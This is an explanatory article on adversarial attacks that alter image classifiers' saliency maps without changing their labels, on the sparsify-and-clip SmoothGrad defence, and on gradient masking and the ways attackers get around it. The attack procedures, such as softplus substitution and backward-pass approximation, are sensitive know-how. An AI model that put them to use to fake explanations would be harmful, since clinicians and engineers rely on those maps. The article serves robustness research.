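# Sparsified and clipped saliency maps as a defence against gradient attacks, and gradient masking in explanation methods

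## What is a saliency map, and what does it mean to attack one?

A saliency map shows how much each part of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's prediction. For an image classifier, a program that sorts photographs into categories such as "dog" or "trailer truck", the map holds one score per pixel. Drawn as a heatmap, it highlights the regions that most influenced the prediction. Many researchers call it an attribution map. Engineers use these maps to debug models, and some medical systems lay them over a scan next to the suggested diagnosis.

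Researchers have known since 2017 that a change to an image too small to see can move the bright regions of its saliency map without changing the classifier's answer. One family of defences leaves the model alone and changes the map. It keeps only the highest scores (sparsifying), caps them at a common maximum (clipping) and averages the result over noisy copies of the input. Most attacks on maps follow a gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to the input disturbs the map most, and a map of zeros and ones has hardly any gradient to follow. So when an attack on such a map fails, the map may be stable, or the attacker may just have lost the gradient that guides the attack. Telling these apart requires knowing what the map measures and what the attacker is trying to do to it.

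### From a class score to a map

A classifier takes an image x, represented as a list of pixel values, and computes a number for each category, called the class score. It predicts the category with the highest score. S(x) denotes the score of the predicted category.

The gradient of S at x is a list of partial derivatives, one for each pixel value. The entry ∂S/∂x_j is the rate at which the score changes as pixel value j increases and all the others stay fixed. In a linear model, where S is a weighted sum of the inputs, that derivative is the weight on input j and is the same for every image. Deep networks are not linear, so their gradient at x describes how the score changes only near x.

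Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this idea to deep image classifiers and took the absolute value of each derivative as the pixel's score. Dropping the sign makes sense for photographs: a dark ball on a bright background gives negative derivatives, a white ball on a dark one gives positive derivatives, and in both cases the ball is what counts. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, also divide by the total:

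I_j(x) = |∂S/∂x_j| / (|∂S/∂x_1| + … + |∂S/∂x_d|)

The scores then add up to 1, so an attacker gains nothing by dimming the whole map evenly and has to change the relative importance of pixels.

Raw gradient maps look grainy, with bright specks scattered over regions that seem irrelevant to a person. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that the derivatives fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. They moved an image by small steps towards a copy that no person could tell from the original, with the network classifying every image on the way correctly, and plotted the derivatives for one pixel. These swung widely. If the gradient at a single point is that erratic, an average over the neighbourhood should be more meaningful, and that average is SmoothGrad:

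SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · [M(x + e₁) + … + M(x + e_n)]

Here M is the ordinary gradient map and each e is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues found that σ between 10% and 20% of the image's range of pixel values worked best, and that using more than about 50 copies changed little. They judged this by eye, since nobody has a true map to compare against. They also noticed that a few pixels had gradients far above the rest, which could make the picture almost black, so they capped these at the 99th percentile for display purposes.

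Gradients can also miss an input's importance when the output saturates. *Robust Explainability*, a 2021 tutorial by Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, gives the example of the one-input function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat afterwards. For any larger x the gradient is zero, even though x alone raised the output to 1. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both address this problem, and both have been attacked. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a straight line from a reference image (often a black one) to the input image, then multiplies by the difference between the two images. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on the reference and passes the differences back through the network.

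### How small is a small change?

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image. The L∞ size of δ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and its L2 size is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The two can disagree badly. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. Shift every one of them by 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the L∞ size is 8 while the L2 size is about 3,100. Now change one value by the full 255 and leave the others alone: both sizes are 255. By L∞ the second change is some thirty times bigger than the first, and by L2 it is twelve times smaller. In general, for d values,

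‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

so a promise of stability up to L2 size r covers every L∞ perturbation only up to r/√d, and for an image √d is close to 400. Ghorbani and colleagues chose L∞ because it keeps tight control over how far any individual pixel can move.

### Attacks on predictions and attacks on explanations

The older and better-known kind of attack adds a nearly invisible perturbation to the input so that the classifier gives a different label. An explanation attack changes the saliency map but keeps the label the same. Nielsen and colleagues point out that these attacks place opposite requirements on a good map, which should stay stable under small changes that don't affect the label but change visibly when a prediction attack has flipped it.

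Ghorbani and colleagues wrote the explanation attack as an optimisation problem:

maximise D( I(x), I(x + δ) ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and with the same predicted class for x + δ as for x

D is any measure of how different two maps are, and ε is the size limit. How much room the label constraint leaves the attacker depends on the network. In the simplest non-linear model, a weighted sum followed by one non-linear function, the direction that changes the map most is also the direction that changes the score most, so an attacker could hardly change one without changing the other. In deeper networks the two directions differ. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between them on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and describe them as orthogonal, meaning at right angles.

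### Ghorbani, Abid and Zou's iterative attack

The attacker first picks what "different" should mean. Ghorbani and colleagues offer three choices for D, each a smooth function of the pixel scores.

The top-k objective takes the k highest-scoring pixels of the original map and sets D to minus the sum of their scores in the new map, so raising D shifts importance away from them. The mass-center objective sets D to the distance between the original map's center of mass (the average pixel position, weighted by score) and the new map's. For the targeted objective, the attacker chooses a region in advance and sets D to the total score inside it, so raising D shifts importance towards that region.

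From there the procedure is the same for all of them:

1. Start at the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of D with respect to every pixel value. D is itself built from a gradient, so this step needs second derivatives, and for networks of ReLU units the attacker has to substitute a smooth stand-in called softplus.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
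4. Pull back any pixel value that has drifted more than ε from where it began.
5. Repeat P times. Among all the images visited, return the one with the largest D that still gets the original label.

The attack uses the label only at the end, to discard images whose predicted label has changed. This works because the changes to the image that most affect the map are very different from those that most affect the score. Ghorbani and colleagues used P = 300 steps of size α = 0.5. At ε = 8, a pixel value can reach its limit in 16 steps, so most of the run is a search within the allowed range.

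They measured the damage with two scores that have since become standard. Top-K overlap is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that are still among the K highest after the attack. Spearman's rank correlation is the correlation between the pixels' score rankings in the two maps, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, used the same attack to test their own defence but replaced Spearman's measure with Kendall's, because on traffic signs and flowers Spearman's values were often too high to match what they saw in the maps. Kendall's measure counts how many pairs of pixels keep their order and how many swap.

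In their main experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues attacked plain gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, using 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled images, and SqueezeNet, a small pre-trained classifier. As a baseline, they randomly moved every pixel value up or down by ε. At ε = 8, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for any of the three methods. The top-k and mass-center attacks were far more effective than this random noise, and about equal to each other on both measures. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack. No attack changed the predicted label or significantly shifted the classifier's confidence in it. The targeted attack has no average result because someone has to choose a region for each image, but in one example the predicted label was still "trailer truck"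 while the highlighted area in all three maps moved to a cloud above the truck.

Two unrelated maps of a photograph with about 50,000 pixels would share roughly 2% of their top 1,000, so a 30% overlap is well above chance. The figure also makes the change seem larger than it looks. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and disturbed only local pockets. Top-K overlap counts only exact pixel matches, so it can collapse when a bright patch shifts by two or three pixels, even though a person would see the same patch. Of the measures they tried, the shift in the center of mass agreed best with how different the maps looked, and on that measure the mass-center attack did the most damage. Anyone who reports a low overlap after an attack should therefore also report the overlap after random noise of the same size.

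### Copying a chosen map

The top-k and mass-center attacks wreck a map without controlling what replaces it. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, asked for more. They picked a target map T in advance and looked for an altered image x′ whose map matches T, whose output is nearly the same as before, and which looks like the original. They found it by gradient descent on a loss with two terms:

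L = ‖h(x′) − T‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

Here h is the explanation method, g is the network's full list of outputs, and γ is the weight on the second term. The first term moves the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output close to the original. This is stricter than Ghorbani's constraint because it covers the output for every category, not just the predicted label. Neither term limits the size of the perturbation. Dombrowski and colleagues checked afterwards how close the altered images were to the originals.

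They tested six methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation (which discards negative signals on the way back through the network), layer-wise relevance propagation and pattern attribution. The last two pass relevance back layer by layer, each under its own rules. For each method, they drew 100 random images for VGG-16, a widely used ImageNet classifier. The target was the map of a second random image, so a photograph of a dog, for instance, had to produce the map of a cat. The attack took 500 to 1,500 steps, depending on the method.

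The attack worked for all six methods. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, the altered images closely resembled the originals, every image kept its class, and the median change in the output was on the order of 0.001. In the paper's opening example, the heatmap was made to spell out "this explanation was manipulated". Results for gradient maps were comparable on three other network designs, and the attack also worked on CIFAR-10.

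When Dombrowski and colleagues aimed the same kind of attack directly at SmoothGrad maps, the manipulated maps ended up further from the target than in attacks on plain maps. Averaging over noise seems to give some protection, even against an attacker who knows about it.

### Why it matters, and whether it is still true

Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses the map of a malignant tissue image to decide where to take a biopsy. An altered image could keep the correct diagnosis but direct the needle to the wrong place, and a check on the diagnosis alone would not detect the problem. This example is hypothetical, but there is evidence that clinicians do act on maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose diagnostic accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction and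 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps added. The review counts the gain from adding maps as no real improvement. Of the decisions the surgeons changed because of an explanation, 31% were wrong, even though nobody had tampered with the maps. Maps can also change without an attacker. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* (2026), a clinical review, warns that ordinary baseline noise or a slightly moving electrode can shift the heatmap on a heart trace without changing the classification.

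Both attack papers are old, and the networks they attacked are older, but the weakness persists. According to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), it is well documented that an attacker can produce arbitrary maps with negligible changes to the prediction. It is less clear how severe the weakness is in a given model, and recent measurements are not fully consistent.

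*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) attacks saliency maps without needing gradients of the attack objective. It takes the image's second most likely class, picks a photograph that the model assigns to that class with high confidence, finds the pixel values that matter most in that photograph, and blends them faintly into the original image. This takes one step and requires only the model's predictions and maps. For ViT-B16, a transformer (a newer type of network than the ones above), blending in the top 10% of the positively scored values at 3% strength changed the saliency map by about 50% of its total score, against 24% for Gaussian noise at the matching setting. The model's confidence moved by less than one percentage point on average. On the older ResNet-18, the same setting gave 49% against 40% for noise, so noise alone could produce most of the change on that network, much as Ghorbani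 and colleagues had found with random signs.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, searched for the worst perturbation and measured how far it turned the map, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 2. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 scored 0.61, a turn of about 35 degrees. Training with a larger learning rate, which tends to lower the network's curvature (how fast its gradient changes as the input moves), reduced the score to 0.10. Their transformer, another ViT-B/16, scored only 0.11 without any protection. That is hard to reconcile with Pesce and colleagues, who found the transformer the more vulnerable of their two networks. Among other differences, though, Mehrpanah and colleagues trained from scratch on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, while Pesce and colleagues attacked models pre-trained on the full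 set and used a cruder method. Neither result supports a general claim that newer architectures are safe or unsafe.

Models that handle images and text together are also vulnerable, at least in part. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. Its heatmaps compare each patch of the image with the text and use no gradients. On ImageNet, the top patches before and after the attack had an intersection-over-union of 0.45 to 0.55, while no predicted probability changed by more than 0.004. Intersection-over-union is the number of shared patches divided by the number in either set, so these values correspond to a top-K overlap of roughly 62% to 71%. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, the intersection-over-union was 0.73 to 0.87, a fairly mild disturbance. On average, the maps changed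 much less than in the wholesale replacement that Dombrowski and colleagues achieved on VGG-16.

Researchers also disagree about what such tests measure. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that the usual notion of a robust map largely ignores differences in the model's outputs, and they want a metric that exposes the weaknesses of the attribution method rather than the network. Ghorbani and colleagues had already conceded part of this. A gradient map shows the network's sensitivity at one exact input. After an attack, it shows the sensitivity at a slightly different input, and it is correct both times. On that reading, the network is fragile rather than the map, and a defence that changes only the map leaves the network just as fragile.

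## How do thresholding and clipping change a saliency map?

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) introduced the sparsify-and-clip defence by adding a step to SmoothGrad. Before averaging the maps of the noisy copies, their method uses a simple rule to change the scores in each map. Three of the rules they tried are related, and the defence depends on the differences between them.

### The rules

Let g(x) be the gradient map of image x, a list of n scores. The scores must be non-negative, so we first take the absolute values of any signed derivatives. For a colour image, n counts every colour value, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 scores. Let g_[k](x) be the k-th largest score, so g_[1](x) is the maximum, and let ⌈a⌉ be a rounded up to an integer.

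Scaled SmoothGrad divides every score by the largest one:

h_i(x) = g_i(x) / g_[1](x)

Sparsified SmoothGrad replaces the largest fraction τ of the scores with 1 and everything else with 0:

h_i(x) = 1 if g_i(x) ≥ g_[⌈τn⌉](x), and 0 otherwise

Relaxed Sparsified SmoothGrad has a second parameter γ, no larger than τ. It sets the top fraction γ to 1, sets everything outside the top fraction τ to 0, and scales whatever lies between:

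h_i(x) = 1 if g_i(x) ≥ g_[⌈γn⌉](x)

h_i(x) = 0 if g_i(x) < g_[⌈τn⌉](x)

h_i(x) = g_i(x) / g_[⌈γn⌉](x) otherwise

With γ = 0, nothing is clipped and the divisor is the maximum. Levine and colleagues attacked this relaxed version because the hard version has no defined gradients for an attack to follow.

In each case the finished map is the average of h over q noisy copies, with the noise drawn as for SmoothGrad:

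h̃(x) = (1/q) · [h(x + e₁) + … + h(x + e_q)]

This is the sampled map. It estimates the population map, the exact average over all possible noise, which nobody can compute for a deep network.

### Ten pixels

This example uses an image with ten grey pixels and one noisy copy of it. The second column gives the raw scores. The relaxed rule uses γ = 0.2, so it clips two pixels. Both thresholded versions use τ = 0.5, so each keeps five pixels.

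| Pixel | Raw gradient | Scaled | Sparsified, τ = 0.5 | Relaxed, γ = 0.2, τ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

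Scaling does not improve this map. Pixel 1 scores five times as high as the next highest pixel, and the other nine scaled scores lie between 0.01 and 0.20, so they would all look nearly black on a heatmap. These scaled scores also depend on pixel 1. If pixel 1 scored 2.00 in another noisy copy and the other pixels' raw scores stayed the same, every other scaled score would halve.

Clipping removes that dependence. The relaxed rule divides by the second-largest score, 0.20, so pixels 3 to 5 spread out between 0.60 and 0.90, and pixel 1 could rise to 2.00 or 200 without changing their values. But the finished column no longer shows that pixel 1 was far ahead, and pixels 1 and 2 look equally important.

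The order of the small scores in the tail is often due to noise, and sparsifying sets all of them to 0. The map then no longer distinguishes pixel 6, which just missed the threshold, from pixel 10, which had almost no influence. The hard version also gives the five remaining pixels the same value.

In the relaxed column, values don't jump at the clipping level, because a score that rises to 0.20 reaches exactly 1. They do jump at the lower threshold. If pixel 6's score rises from 0.10 to 0.13, it overtakes pixel 5 and its value goes from 0 to 0.65, while pixel 5's value drops from 0.60 to 0 even though its score hasn't changed. The height of the jump is the smallest surviving score divided by the clipping level, here 0.12/0.20. Clipping limits the outlier but makes this jump larger, since without clipping it would be only 0.12. In the hard version the jump is 1.

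### Threshold first, average afterwards

The method ranks the pixels in each noisy copy separately and averages last, which softens those jumps that would otherwise make a poor defence. Under the hard rule, a pixel's final score is the fraction of copies in which it ranks in the top ⌈τn⌉. If pixels 5 and 6 swap places across the cutoff in one copy out of four, they score 0.75 and 0.25. A small change to the image that alters the selection in a few copies therefore changes the final scores only a little.

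Voting also stops a single copy from dominating. For example, if a pixel scores 0.90 in one copy and 0.02 in three others, while its neighbour scores 0.20 in all four, an ordinary average ranks the first pixel higher, at 0.24 to 0.20. With a cut-off near 0.12 in every copy, the first pixel gets one vote out of four, a score of 0.25, and its neighbour gets all four, a score of 1.

The defence thresholds each noisy gradient before averaging, which can change how the pixels rank. This order is easy to get backwards, because people often threshold finished maps for display. *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023), a study of how networks use the shape of whole objects, averages the noisy gradients, rescales the result to run from 0 to 1 and then thresholds it into a black-and-white mask. The picture is cleaner, but thresholding a finished map can't change which pixels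 rank highest, so it doesn't make the top K more stable. A small change near the threshold can also switch a pixel from 0 to 1 in the picture that the user sees.

The hard rule puts exactly ⌈τn⌉ ones into every copy's map (ignoring exact ties), whatever the network or image, so the zeros are no evidence that the model relies on few pixels. Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately perturbed images, makes the raw gradient map sparse, and that sparsity does come from the model. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) traces it to the training objective, which amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on how much the network's loss varies. In Sparsified SmoothGrad, the informative part is whether the noisy copies select the same pixels. If noise shuffled the ranking completely, every pixel would score close to τ, so in a map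 with τ = 0.1, a score of 0.1 is what chance alone would give.

### Ranks or magnitudes?

Levine, Singla and Feizi justify discarding the sizes of the scores by arguing that the ranks matter more for interpretation. A person looking at a heatmap wants to know which parts of the image mattered most, and learns little from the fact that the brightest pixel had a derivative of 1.00 and the next had 0.20. Top-K overlap reflects the same view, since it also ignores the sizes of the scores. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* that tasks that use saliency maps, such as finding an object in a picture, usually depend on the top pixels. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, accept that a sparsified map no longer reflects absolute values and treat relative rank as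 the important part.

Common practice gives this some support, because the software that draws saliency maps already changes the magnitudes. The cap that Smilkov and colleagues used for display corresponds to γ = 0.01. For integrated gradients, Google Cloud's *Configure feature-based visualization settings* suggests starting with limits at the 70th and 99.9th percentiles, similar to τ = 0.3 and γ = 0.001, and tightening them if the map looks noisy. For XRAI, which highlights regions instead of single pixels, the same guide suggests starting with no limits.

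Captum, Meta's library for explaining models, also clips by default, but it takes the largest scores that together make up 2% of the map's total, sets them to 1 and divides the rest by the smallest of them. This rule does not help with the ten pixels. Their scores add up to 1.87 and pixel 1 alone makes up 53% of that, so only pixel 1 is clipped, the divisor is 1.00 and pixel 2 stays at 0.20. The setting would have to rise from 2% to about 54% before the divisor fell to 0.20. A single pixel is much less likely to hold 2% of the total in a photograph with 50,000 pixels, but the example shows why it is safer against outliers to clip a fraction of the pixels, whatever their scores, as Levine and colleagues do.

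Clipping for display is still weaker evidence than it looks, because it is applied once, to a finished map, and the original values remain available. The defence discards the original values for every noisy copy before averaging, so they can't be recovered from the result.

How much that matters depends on the kind of map. The entries of a plain gradient map don't add up to anything a user needs, so the loss is modest. Integrated gradients, however, add up to the prediction score, so their sizes can be used to explain where the prediction came from (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*). In one of the paper's examples, a network predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. Bonded pairs of atoms contribute 46% of the score, and all other pairs contribute −3%. These percentages can't be calculated from a map of zeros and ones or from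 a map without signs.

Processing also makes maps harder to compare between images. Multiplying all ten raw scores by ten leaves every processed column in the table unchanged, so the map for an image the model is extremely sensitive to can be identical to the map for one it hardly reacts to. Scaled SmoothGrad has this problem even before thresholding. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) avoids it by dividing all maps by a single maximum taken over the whole test set of 1,000 examples, which keeps their strengths comparable. However, one extreme image can then darken all the others, which is the same outlier problem, but between images instead of within one.

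The hard rule discards part of the ranking, so even a user who cares only about ranks loses information. Pixels above the cutoff in every copy all get a score of exactly 1, and the map gives no order among them. With 50 copies, a score can take only 51 values, while a photograph can have more than 150,000 scores, so many must tie. Levine and colleagues expected ties to be very unlikely in practice, but that can't be right in general for a sampled map.

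Liu and colleagues ran into this when they measured how often a map's top pixels fell inside the outlined object in a photograph. With ties broken at random, as in the original method, the accuracy of Sparsified SmoothGrad for fewer than ten top pixels was so low that they left it out of their plot. They also tried breaking ties by the summed scores of all the noisy maps, which brings the magnitudes back in through a side door. Their own method still did better. It keeps the voting but lets each copy award points by rank:

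v_j = (1/Z) · 1 / (1 + e^(η(j − k*)))

Here j is a pixel's rank in that copy, k* is the rank at which the points have fallen to half, η controls how steeply they fall, and Z makes the points add up to 1. Sparsified SmoothGrad is the limiting case in which the points drop from 1 to 0 in a single step. With k* = 5 and η = 1, and before division by Z, the ten pixels would get about 0.98, 0.95, 0.88, 0.73, 0.50, 0.27, 0.12, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. Each change in rank now changes a pixel's points, and pixels 5 and 6 differ by 0.23 instead of the 1 they differ by under the hard rule. The points still depend only on rank, so pixel 2 would get 0.95 whether its raw score was 0.20 or 0.99.

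### Choosing τ and γ

No formula gives the right parameter values. Levine and colleagues used τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01 for their attack tests, so for a CIFAR-10 picture, 308 of the 3,072 scores survive in each noisy copy and 31 of those reach the cap. Their sample CIFAR-10 maps use noise with σ equal to 0.2 of the pixel intensity range, the upper end of what Smilkov and colleagues had recommended for SmoothGrad. With γ = 0 their provable guarantees were nearly empty, but with γ = 0.01 they were almost as good as for the hard version.

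With τ = 1 and γ = 0, the relaxed rule neither cuts nor clips, and the result is scaled SmoothGrad. Setting γ equal to τ leaves no room between the thresholds and gives the hard rule. With ⌈τn⌉ = 1, only the highest-scoring pixel in each copy counts, and the map records how often each pixel scored highest. The hard rule with τ = 1 turns every score into 1. No attack can change that map, but it doesn't show which pixels matter, so a high stability figure means little without the value of τ.

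Between those extremes, τ sets the scale of the detail. Anani and colleagues, who also turn each noisy map into zeros and ones before combining them, varied the fraction of pixels they kept. On a picture of a fish, layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the eye when they kept 5% of the pixels and the whole fish when they kept 50%. Methods that score individual input pixels did better with a larger fraction, because noise keeps changing their rankings. Methods that build a coarse map from activations deep inside the network did better with a smaller fraction, which narrows their broad blobs to more specific regions. Anani and colleagues also overlaid the maps for several fractions, so that the pixels kept at the smallest fraction appear darkest. This recovers part of the ranking that any single threshold discards, and the user doesn't have to choose a single τ.

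## Why can an attack fail although the map is still vulnerable?

The explanation attack by Ghorbani and colleagues moves every pixel value up or down according to the sign of a gradient. If that gradient is exactly zero, its sign is also zero and the image doesn't change. The map then stays the same, and the top-K overlap is 100%, the best score a defence can get. Even a very fragile map would get this score, because the attack never tests it on a changed image.

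### Gradient masking

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, introduced the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Their example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives every input the label of the closest training example. Its output changes only when the input becomes closer to an example with a different label, so the gradient is zero at almost every point. An attacker can still build a smooth version of the classifier, attack that, and use the altered inputs against the real one.

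Papernot and colleagues also showed that an attacker can get around masking without knowing the model's internals or seeing its gradients. They sent handwritten digits to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, trained a simple substitute model on the answers, and used the substitute's gradients to alter digits. With 800 queries to each service, 96% of the altered digits fooled Amazon's model and 89% fooled Google's.

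In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) counts any gradient that is useless to an attack as masked, whether it is zero, tiny, noisy or points the wrong way. In his example, a staircase function placed in front of an ordinary undefended network rounds every input value to the nearest of 255 steps. The rounding barely affects the network, which stays as fragile as before, but the gradient is now zero almost everywhere. CLEVER, which estimates robustness from gradients at randomly chosen points, would record only zeros and rate the network as extremely robust.

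In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) identified three causes of masking in defences whose design makes it unavoidable. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains an operation that has no derivative or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients come from defences that draw random numbers at test time, so a gradient computed from one draw is inaccurate for other draws. Vanishing or exploding gradients typically come from defences that run a network many times, feeding each output into the next run. This multiplies so many derivatives that the product becomes extremely small or extremely large.

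Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences against prediction attacks from ICLR 2018, a large machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model, but none offered a proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Under tailored attacks, accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for six of these and to 55% for the seventh. These results concern predictions, but the sparsify-and-clip defence for saliency maps, which appeared a year later, contains a threshold and random noise, both of which can obfuscate gradients.

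Comparing attacks often reveals masking. An attack should succeed more often when it takes many small steps instead of one large step, when it uses gradients, and when it is allowed to make larger changes to the input. If any of these doesn't hold, the gradients are probably masked. Gomes (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*. In an extreme case, Gomes trained a CIFAR-10 network on single-step attacks. The network correctly classified 71% of clean images but 88.5% of images altered by a single-step attack. A 25-step attack reduced its accuracy to 0%.

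Similar checks work for saliency maps. With no limit on the size of the change, an attacker could replace the photograph with any other photograph of the same class, so the overlap between the original and attacked maps should drop to the level expected for two such photographs. If it stays higher, the search has got stuck.

Gradient masking can arise unintentionally. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, studied a privacy technique that clips the weight updates during training and adds noise to them. It does not clip saliency maps. On one of their two small networks, some settings made the attack's success rate level off after about ten steps, short of 100%. An earlier study had mistaken such a plateau for a gain in robustness.

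### Where a saliency map loses its gradient

A prediction attack needs only the first derivatives of the class score, but an explanation attack on a gradient map needs the second derivatives.

Even a plain gradient map, with no defence, masks its gradient if the network uses ReLU units, as most image classifiers do. A ReLU computes max(0, z). Its slope is 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z, so its second derivative is 0 everywhere except at z = 0, where it does not exist. A network of such units divides the space of images into many small regions and is linear inside each one, so the gradient map is constant within a region and jumps at the border. Dombrowski and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to minimise their loss, because the derivative of the gradient map was proportional to the second derivative of the ReLU, which is zero.

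Other papers report the same problem. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) uses second derivatives to measure interactions between pairs of inputs, and notes that such methods find none in a ReLU network. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021) says that attacks based on second derivatives will not work on ReLU models. The calculation does fail, but ReLU networks still have fragile maps, as the attacks on SqueezeNet and VGG-16 showed. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the second derivative of the ReLU as a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike at zero with an area of 1. All the curvature is therefore at the borders between the network's linear regions. A second derivative computed at one point misses it, but a small change to the image may cross many borders.

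If the map explains the predicted probability instead of the class score, some second derivative remains, but only from softmax, the curved function that turns scores into probabilities. *SmoothHess* (2023) tested attacks that use this curvature on three sets of small images. Adding it to the plain gradient generally made the attacks more effective, but they were still weaker than attacks that followed a SmoothGrad gradient, except in the mildest attack on handwritten digits.

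Thresholding adds a second obstacle to gradient attacks. By the chain rule, the derivative of the finished map with respect to the image is the derivative of the map with respect to the raw scores times the derivative of the raw scores with respect to the image. The ReLU makes the second factor zero. Hard thresholding makes the first factor zero too, because each pixel in the map stays at 0 or 1 until its rank crosses the cutoff, when it jumps to the other value. The gradient therefore remains zero if an attacker fixes only one factor.

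The relaxed rule gives an attack only a little gradient to follow. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) uses settings (γ = 0.01, τ = 0.1) under which only the 9% of elements between the two cutoffs in each noisy copy have a derivative of their own, which is 277 values for a CIFAR-10 picture. The share is somewhat higher in the finished map, because different elements fall between the cutoffs in different copies.

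In the table of ten pixels from the previous section, the attacker can detect some changes in raw score but not others. Raising the raw score of pixel 3 from 0.18 to 0.19 raises its value in the map from 0.90 to 0.95. Raising the raw score of pixel 2, which sets the clipping level, from 0.20 to 0.21 lowers the value of pixel 3 from 0.90 to 0.86. Both changes give the attacker a usable derivative. The raw score of pixel 1 could fall from 1.00 to 0.21, or that of pixel 6 rise from 0.10 to 0.11, and neither change would affect the map, although a slightly larger rise would bring pixel 6 into it.

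Clipping hinders the top-k attack, which tries to lower the saliency of the most important pixels. If a pixel reaches the cap in every noisy copy, its derivative is zero, so the gradient doesn't show the attacker how to change the image to lower that pixel's saliency. These pixels matter most to the attack's objective.

The noise also makes the gradient stochastic. The sampled map depends on the particular noise draws, and an attacker who doesn't know them has to use different ones. With few noisy copies, the gradient can differ a good deal from one sampled map to the next.

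### Putting a gradient back

Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues both dealt with the ReLU in the same way. They searched for the altered image on a copy of the network with softplus units in place of the ReLUs, and then tested that image on the original network:

softplus_β(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

The parameter β sets how sharply the curve bends. Its second derivative peaks at β/4 at z = 0 and falls off quickly on both sides. With β = 10, it is 2.5 at zero and still about 2 at z = 0.1. With β = 100, it is 25 at zero and only 0.005 at z = 0.1. A large β approximates the ReLU closely but brings back the vanishing and exploding gradients, because nearly all units contribute almost nothing and a few contribute a great deal. A small β gives a smooth gradient, but for a network that differs slightly from the one under attack.

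Dombrowski and colleagues gradually raised β from 10 to 100 during the search. This gave slightly better results, but the attack also worked without it. For DenseNet-121, they had to raise β from 30 to 300, because at lower values the softplus copy produced maps that did not resemble the original's. Raising β did not speed up the attack on layer-wise relevance propagation. The rules of that method do not explicitly involve the second derivative of the ReLU, so not every kind of map has this problem.

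*H-Sets* (2026), which looks for groups of image regions that act together, still replaces the ReLU with a smooth approximation because it needs second derivatives. The paper reports choosing this approximation over softplus because the resulting explanations were less noisy.

Softplus does not solve the gradient problem caused by the threshold. For operations without a derivative, Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attacker runs the defended model forwards unchanged, including the threshold, but computes the gradient using the derivative of a smooth function that behaves similarly to the operation. In the simplest version, the operation is a clean-up step that returns nearly the same image it received, so the attacker treats its derivative as 1. A threshold does not return its input, so an attack on a sparsified map needs a better approximation,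 such as an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 around the cutoff.

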